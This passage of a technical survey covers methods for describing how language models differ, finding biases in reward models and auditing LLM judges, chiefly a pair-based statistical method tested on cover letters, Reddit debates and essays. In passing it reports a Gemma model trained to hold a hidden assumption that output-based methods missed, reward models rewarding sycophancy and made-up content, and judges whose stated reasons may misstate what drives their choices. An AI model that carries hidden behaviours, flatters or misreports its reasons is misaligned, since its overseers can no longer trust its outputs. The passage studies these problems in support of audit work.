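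One comparison was between the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Prompting produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information", which had an abstraction rating of 3.0. The autoencoder's description mentioned the vertical bars and hyphens that form Markdown tables, and was rated 1.33. Both descriptions were right about 96 percent of the time. A direct count found tables in 0.7 percent of the stable version's responses and 13.9 percent of the preview's.

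Each method also found differences the other missed. Only prompting revealed that the fine-tuned Qwen wrote shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. The autoencoder revealed that the model promoted aggressive, rapid-growth strategies, although the description also included an irrelevant remark about pronouns.

The two studies disagree about which method is more reliable. Jiang and colleagues found that the autoencoder's hypotheses passed checks more often in ten-model comparisons, while Kempf and colleagues, who compared only two models at a time, found that prompting usually had the higher pass rate. Jiang and colleagues found little difference between the methods in two-model comparisons. Prompting may be less reliable mainly when it has to summarise differences among many models.

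Neither method found the hidden behaviour in the third comparison, which involved a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user is female. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit this assumption, and fewer than 7 percent of the responses to those prompts contained it. Methods that rely on outputs can't find behaviour that hardly ever appears in them. Comparing the models' internal features, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does, might reveal more but requires access to the models.

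### Real differences in broad words

Comparing two models' outputs removes a concept only when the models are about equal on it. If model A's off-route suggestions make its Lisbon answers livelier, "more engaging" correctly describes the difference and would pass a statistical test, but a developer couldn't learn from it what model A does. Dunlap and colleagues warn that users may prefer an "engaging" model because it is more accurate, and its accurate answers also happen to seem more engaging. They add that when one model is much more accurate than the other, the search may return mostly concepts about accuracy.

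The lists from Jiang and colleagues show how weak a check can be. According to one description that came from clustering and passed the check, LLaVA-Next's response is either more complete and explanatory or "significantly less helpful". Almost any difference in quality fits one half of that description. Its measured gap was 1.5 points, just above the cut-off.

A description can be abstract without being generic. The description of harmful advice received the highest possible abstraction rating, yet it identifies a serious fault. The one about vertical bars and hyphens is very concrete but got the lowest possible rating for interest. Kempf and colleagues give "Model A produces better responses" as an example of a description that is too abstract to be useful. It is generic because it could apply to any pair of models and doesn't suggest what to look for.

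Testing a description on other kinds of prompts measures its specificity more directly. Pope and colleagues group prompts by subject, propose a hypothesis from about 20 pairs of responses in one group, and test it on other prompts from that group. They then measure how well it distinguishes the two models in the remaining groups. A hypothesis about off-route places should distinguish the models well on travel prompts and no better than chance on programming prompts, while "more engaging" might do moderately well on both. A low score in other groups shows where the difference applies and doesn't make the hypothesis worse.

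### Searching for biases in reward models

Researchers can also search for properties that raise a reward model's scores when they shouldn't. To test a property, they can edit a response to change that property and score it again. If the two versions differ in nothing else, a change in the score is much better evidence that the property affects the score than a correlation across different responses.

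Many studies still start from known biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models and found that all three problems persist. It also found biases related to the styles of particular models and the order of answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a reply to a prompt, then analysed the scores with word lists from psychology. Reward models built on Llama favoured different values from those built on Gemma, and the paper traced the differences to the base models.

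Open-ended searches can find biases that nobody thought to list. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. Redundant spacing is a very specific concept, and a model asked why one response is better would have little reason to mention it. They also found evidence that refining candidates over several rounds works better than generating many at once and keeping the best.

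*RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 individual pairs of responses, used edited responses to filter the explanations, and merged the rest into six suspected biases. These include redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The last is narrower than "confidence", the kind of attribute that *BiasReducer* (2026) finds and corrects with a sparse autoencoder-style network. *RewardExplainer* then fine-tuned three reward models on data based on the six biases. All three improved on two benchmarks of bias and largely kept their general accuracy. This suggests that the six descriptions identify real biases, though it doesn't show that broader descriptions would have worked less well.

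## Combining explanations of many pairs, 2026

When a language model explains how two responses differ, most prompting methods keep only the names of the concepts it mentions. They merge the names, then have a model score every response from scratch. Arnaudo and colleagues also record which concepts the language model mentioned for each pair, which response it favoured on each one and which concepts it left out. A statistical model then combines these records into scores.

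They tested the method on artificial cover letters, where they knew the right answers, and on Reddit debates. The debates have winning and losing replies, so they give some evidence on whether a more varied set of concepts predicts choices better, though neither dataset contains chatbot preferences.

### From explanations to a table

A language model reads two items at a time and lists the ways they differ. For each difference, it gives a short piece of evidence, a name and a one-sentence description, and identifies the item that shows more of it. The prompt contains no example concepts, forbids names that combine two ideas and rules out length as a difference.

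Each item appeared in 40 comparisons with random partners. For 200 cover letters, this gave 4,000 comparisons, about a fifth of all possible pairs. GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, made the comparisons. The larger GPT-5.4 then grouped different names for the same feature and put names that fit no group under "Other".

The result is a table with a row for each comparison and a column for each feature. An entry is +1 if the language model mentioned the feature and favoured the first item, −1 if it favoured the second, and 0 if it didn't mention the feature. About two thirds of the final entries for the cover letters are 0.

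### The citation and choice model

The statistical model gives every item a score on every feature. If Δ is the first item's score on feature k minus the second's, the two central probabilities are

P(the language model cites feature k) = σ(ln(e^Δ + e^−Δ) + γ_k)

P(the first item wins on k, if cited) = σ(Δ + β)

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), as before. The logarithm in the first line is 0.69 when the items tie and close to the size of the gap when the gap is large, so a bigger difference makes a mention more likely. The number γ_k measures how readily the language model mentions the feature regardless of the items, and β measures any preference for the item shown first. The probability of a +1 in the table is the product of the two probabilities.

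Suppose a language model comparing travel answers mentions clarity at almost every opportunity (γ = 2) but seldom mentions off-route places (γ = −3).

| | Chance of a mention if the answers tie | Chance of a mention if the gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 94% | 98% |
| Off-route places | 9% | 27% |

A mention of off-route places is three times as likely when the answers differ as when they tie, so it is good evidence of a difference. Mentions of clarity are very weak evidence because they are almost as likely when the answers tie. Without separate values of γ, the constant mentions of clarity would look like large differences in clarity. An explanation that omits clarity suggests a tie, since the language model leaves it out 6 percent of the time when the answers tie and 2 percent when the gap is 2.

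This corrects the scores, but it can't add a concept that the language model never mentions. The size of the gap also had only a modest effect on mentions. When Arnaudo and colleagues predicted mentions in held-out comparisons, the squared error was only 7 percent lower than if they had used each feature's average mention rate. When they predicted which letter won on a mentioned feature, the error was 55 percent lower than with a similar baseline. The scores therefore depend mainly on which item the language model favours, and mentions add a little.

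The researchers also proved that the estimated scores approach the true ones as the number of items grows. The proof covers a single feature and assumes that the language model compares every pair at least once, so it doesn't apply directly to their experiments.

### Dropping features with unreliable scores

Some features are mentioned too rarely, or their winners are too inconsistent, for their scores to be informative. The researchers filter these out with two measures. Reliability is the share of variation in a feature's scores that reflects differences between items rather than estimation error. The condition number is high when the comparisons leave some scores poorly determined. For the cover letters, they kept features with a reliability of at least 0.75 and a condition number of at most 10, which left 21 of 32. The table shows six of the 32.

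| Feature | Share of comparisons that mention it | Reliability | Condition number | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experience | 61% | 0.94 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Go experience | 19% | 0.80 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Employer prestige | 7% | 0.82 | 8.3 | Yes |
| Side-project ambition | 19% | 0.87 | 10.5 | No |
| Narrative framing and tone | 16% | 0.72 | 4.9 | No |
| Role alignment | 9% | 0.58 | 10.3 | No |

The language model mentioned "Narrative framing and tone" twice as often as "Employer prestige", but was less consistent about which letters had more of it. The researchers call the framing feature "boilerplate", meaning that the model mentions it regardless of the items being compared. The 10 percent floor in Inverse Constitutional AI would have had the opposite result, keeping the framing feature and dropping employer prestige. "Role alignment", which is about as vague as "helpfulness", also failed.

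However, the filter tests consistency, so a generic concept can pass. For example, "helpfulness" will pass if a language model keeps favouring the same responses on it. A reliable feature can also have a misleading name. "Go experience" passed even though every letter states the same required experience with Go, a programming language. Its scores may reflect how the letters were worded, or sentences about other skills that mention Go.

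*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that this kind of reliability coefficient also falls when the scored items vary less, even if the judge is no worse. In a dataset where few answers suggest off-route places, a feature for such places could fail for that reason alone.

### Recovering 16 planted features

For the test with known answers, the researchers generated 200 applications for a real job as a security software engineer at Google. They filled ten templates with details such as years of experience (three, five or seven), how selective the applicant's university was, and whether the applicant had Python skills. Sixteen of these planted features were targets. The two controls were the number of skills, which duplicates other features, and spelling errors, which the researchers treated as irrelevant to the job. They kept correlations between the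 features low so that a method could recover each one separately.

A method tracks a planted feature if the scores on one of the method's features correlate with the planted feature above 0.4 or below -0.4. Arnaudo and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. In the first, GPT-5.4 read all 200 letters in a single prompt and wrote a scoring guide. In the second, it read 27 random subsets of 40 letters, and a further prompt merged its proposals. GPT-5.4 mini then rated every letter on the resulting features, either once or several times with varied prompts.

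| Method | Cost | Features found | Planted features tracked, of 16 | Found features that mainly measure one planted feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and statistical model | $3.45 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| Whole dataset in one prompt | $0.26 | 21 | 13 | 13 |
| Whole dataset, repeated ratings | $3.42 | 21 | 13 | 14 |
| Pooled subsets | $2.35 | 23 | 12 | 11 |
| Pooled subsets, repeated ratings | $3.27 | 23 | 12 | 11 |

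Spending more on ratings didn't recover any of the missing features, because the scoring guides didn't include them. The guide written from the whole dataset includes "Evidence specificity", "Impact articulation", "Maintainer mindset" and "Security rigor ethos", but has no entry for the applicant's university, the prestige of their employer or the number of programming languages they know. GPT-5.4 apparently chose broad qualities over plain facts, much as proposers do with preference data.

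Reading fewer letters at a time did not solve the problem. The subsets may have produced proposals for all 16 planted features, with some then lost in the merging step. When the researchers merged by embeddings instead, they recovered every planted feature only with a cut-off so strict that it left an unusable number of near-duplicates.

Another comparison separated the benefit of reading pairs from that of the statistical model. The researchers kept the features found from pairs but had GPT-5.4 mini rate the letters on them directly. A single round of ratings tracked 15 planted features, and repeated ratings tracked all 16, so most of the improvement in coverage came from comparing pairs. The statistical model helped separate the features. Of the same 21 features, 16 each mainly measured one planted feature when scored statistically, compared with 14 when rated directly.

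The perfect result is partly luck. When the researchers resampled the comparisons and repeated the grouping step, the method tracked 14 or 15 planted features in nearly every run. They also compared the methods on 50 resampled sets of letters, which left about 25 comparisons per letter instead of 40. The pair-based method tracked on average 2.2 more planted features than the single prompt, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 4.0. Its average lead over the pooled subsets was 2.1, with an interval from 0 to 3.0. The advantage is probably real but smaller than in the main results, and the pair-based method costs 13 times as much as the single prompt.

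The letters also suit the method because they differ in many independent, plainly stated facts, which a model reading two letters side by side is very unlikely to miss. Two chatbot responses seldom differ in such clear and separate ways.

### Three sets of features for debates

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Earlier researchers had paired each reply that won a delta with a reply to the same post that covered a similar topic but did not win one. The task is to predict which of the two won.

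Arnaudo and colleagues obtained features in three ways. For the pair-based set, GPT-5.4 mini made 6,000 comparisons among 300 exchanges, each a post and one reply. The statistical filter kept 16 of the resulting 29 features. For the sample-based set, GPT-5.4 read 1,504 replies in one prompt that didn't indicate which had won, and proposed 42 features. For the no-data set, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only a two-sentence description of such debates and requested 16 features, about as many as it proposed on average when it could choose the number.

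| Set | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-based | 29, of which 16 reliable | Counterexample use, analogical reasoning, confrontational tone |
| Sample-based | 42 | Thought experiment, legal mechanics, privacy sensitivity |
| No data | 16 | Logical coherence, evidence strength, clarity of expression |

The no-data set contains features that a language model proposes from its general knowledge, most of which would suit any argument on any subject. Cho, Ka and colleagues (2024) argued in *DSAI* that language models also rely on such knowledge when they have a dataset to describe. A concept that appears in both a no-data list and a data-based list therefore needs other evidence that it came from the data.

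The pair-based features are more concrete, but the method was not designed to find very narrow ones. It never compared two replies to the same post, and the prompt ruled out differences in subject matter. The grouping step put any appeal specific to one debate in "Other". Before grouping, the researchers also dropped phrases with fewer than ten mentions. The comparisons produced 45,894 mentions of 17,724 different phrases, so this must have removed at least 74 percent of the phrases.

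A concept like "off-route places" could easily be lost at this stage. If the language model labeled it "hidden gems" nine times, "lesser-known sights" nine times and "local districts" nine times, all 27 mentions would be discarded. The method was designed to find varied techniques that recur across subjects, rather than concepts that matter only for travel.

### Calculating effective dimensions

To measure redundancy, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini score 1,600 exchanges on each set of features and calculated the correlation between every two features. The number of effective dimensions, also called the participation ratio, is

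(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along one of several uncorrelated directions.

The case of 16 features with the same correlation r between every two is easy to work out. One eigenvalue is 1 + 15r, and the other fifteen are each 1 − r. They add up to 16, and their squares add up to 16 + 240r², so the number of effective dimensions is

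256 / (16 + 240r²) = 16 / (1 + 15r²)

A correlation of 0.26 gives about 8 effective dimensions, and a correlation of 0.45 gives about 4. Real correlations vary, but the same formula holds if the average squared correlation replaces r². So moderate overlap between many features can remove most of the variety a long list appears to have.

With 16 features, the no-data set had about four effective dimensions. The pair-based set had six to seven when GPT-5.4 mini rated each exchange from 0 to 10, and about eight when it compared exchanges with one another. The scoring method can change the count by one or two.

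Random scoring errors can make features look less related than they are, so without a correction the noisier method would have seemed to find more variety. The researchers corrected for this by scoring each set twice and using correlations between the two rounds. For the full sets, the correction removed 25 to 28 percent of the apparent dimensions from the ratings and 15 to 20 percent from the comparisons.

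Grading criteria for language models' outputs can also overlap. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) graded 210 reports by AI agents on five criteria, two of which had a correlation of 0.74. It concluded that the five probably measure two or three underlying factors, yet each still added some information to decisions about which reports to accept.

Movva and colleagues had judged redundancy by whether concepts remained significant in a joint regression, which requires preference labels. Counting effective dimensions requires only scores, but the count includes variation unrelated to anyone's choice.

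### More variety without better predictions

Arnaudo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each set's scores on 400 pairs of replies and tested it on 800 other pairs. These accuracies come from the 0 to 10 ratings, averaged over two rounds.

| Predictor | Number of features | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features designed by earlier researchers | 3,205 | 63.8% | 60.4–67.0% |
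| Pair-based, all | 29 | 62.6% | 59.4–66.0% |
| Pair-based, reliable | 16 | 62.1% | 58.9–65.5% |
| No data | 16 | 61.3% | 58.0–64.6% |
| Sample-based | 42 | 59.9% | 56.5–63.3% |
| Word count | 1 | 59.3% | 55.9–62.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini picks the winner directly | None | 56.9% | 54.2–59.9% |

The reliable pair-based set predicted seven more of the 800 outcomes correctly than the no-data set. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so this isn't evidence of a real difference. With scores from comparisons, the pair-based set has about twice as many effective dimensions, but its lead was even smaller, at 61.5 to 61.1 percent.

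The sample-based set was also highly varied, but it predicted worst of the three. Its interval overlaps with the others too, but the researchers also ran a paired comparison between equally large random selections from this set and the reliable pair-based set. The pair-based features were 3.6 points more accurate on average, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.4. Some of what GPT-5.4 noticed in the sample, such as whether a reply mentions privacy, may have had little influence on these posters.

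A more varied set need not predict better, because prediction also depends on how closely each feature relates to the outcome. Suppose every feature in a set has a correlation c with the outcome and a correlation r with every other feature. A linear model with k features then explains this share of the variation in the outcome:

kc² / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table compares two invented sets, one of generic features that are good predictors individually and one of varied features that are weaker.

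| | c | r | Explained by 1 feature | By 4 | By 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.20 | 0.45 | 4.0% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| Varied | 0.15 | 0.26 | 2.3% | 5.1% | 7.3% |

The generic set gains less than the varied one when going from 4 features to 16, but is still ahead at 16. The no-data features for the debates also levelled off early, so variety may matter mainly in longer lists.

Variety can still make an explanation more useful. The winning reply scored higher on "Concrete illustration" in 60 percent of pairs and on "Counterexample use" in 58 percent, and a writer could act on either finding. Of the 29 pair-based features, 19 were significantly more common in winning replies. However, the researchers did not hold length fixed, and word count alone predicted 59.3 percent of outcomes. Longer replies have more room for examples and counterexamples, so length may explain part of these results.

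A version for chatbot preferences would probably need to compare responses within one subject to find specific concepts, as Calderon and colleagues did when they grouped similar questions. It would also need many more calls than the 300 they used per domain. Their 400 discovery pairs contain 800 responses, and including each response in 40 comparisons would take 16,000 calls per domain.

### Auditing a model's own decisions

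In an extension of the method, Arnaudo and colleagues use explanations to study what a judge rewards. The judge first picks the better of two essays, then lists the qualities that the winner has more of. The statistical model links the choice to the scores on all the features:

P(the first essay wins) = σ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + β)

P(the judge cites feature k) = σ(the winner's lead on k + γ_k)

Each essay's total score is therefore the sum of its scores on named features. A feature whose scores vary widely between essays has more influence on the total, so the researchers measure a feature's importance to the judge by the standard deviation of its scores.

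They applied this to 100 essays by English learners and 100 persuasive essays by school students. The four judges were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Each judge compared the same 2,000 pairs from each collection. For the learners' essays, the features shared by at least three judges concerned vocabulary, mechanics and organisation. For the persuasive essays, the features shared by all four included control of the thesis and development of the argument. The prompts differed only in how they described the task and essays, so the features reflect what was being judged and aren't just a fixed list that the judges repeat.

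The judges agreed less on how much each feature mattered. On the persuasive essays, the importance of thesis control was between 0.94 and 1.01 for all four judges, but that of sentence-level control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. If order has no effect, an essay that scores one standard deviation higher on sentence-level control has a 69 percent chance of beating an otherwise equal essay at the lowest value and an 89 percent chance at the highest. Order also strongly influenced some judges. The largest position effect was 2.6, enough for an essay in the favoured position to beat an equal one 93 percent of the time.

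The total scores ranked the essays much as people had, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.92 for the learners' essays and 0.77 to 0.86 for the persuasive ones. Such correlations don't measure how harsh a judge is. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges scored the same 977 essays and had similar correlations with human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their severity differed by up to 219 points, which is more than one step of the marking scale on each of five criteria. Scores from comparisons have no absolute level, so this kind of audit can't detect severity.

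A more serious limitation is that the audit relies on the reasons a judge gives after making its choice. The prompt told judges not to name length as a quality. If a judge favoured longer essays but cited "argument development", the statistical model would wrongly attribute its choices to argument development. The researchers found that the cited qualities match the estimated differences between essays to some extent, but they did not edit the essays to test whether changing one quality changed the verdict, as some studies of reward models have done.
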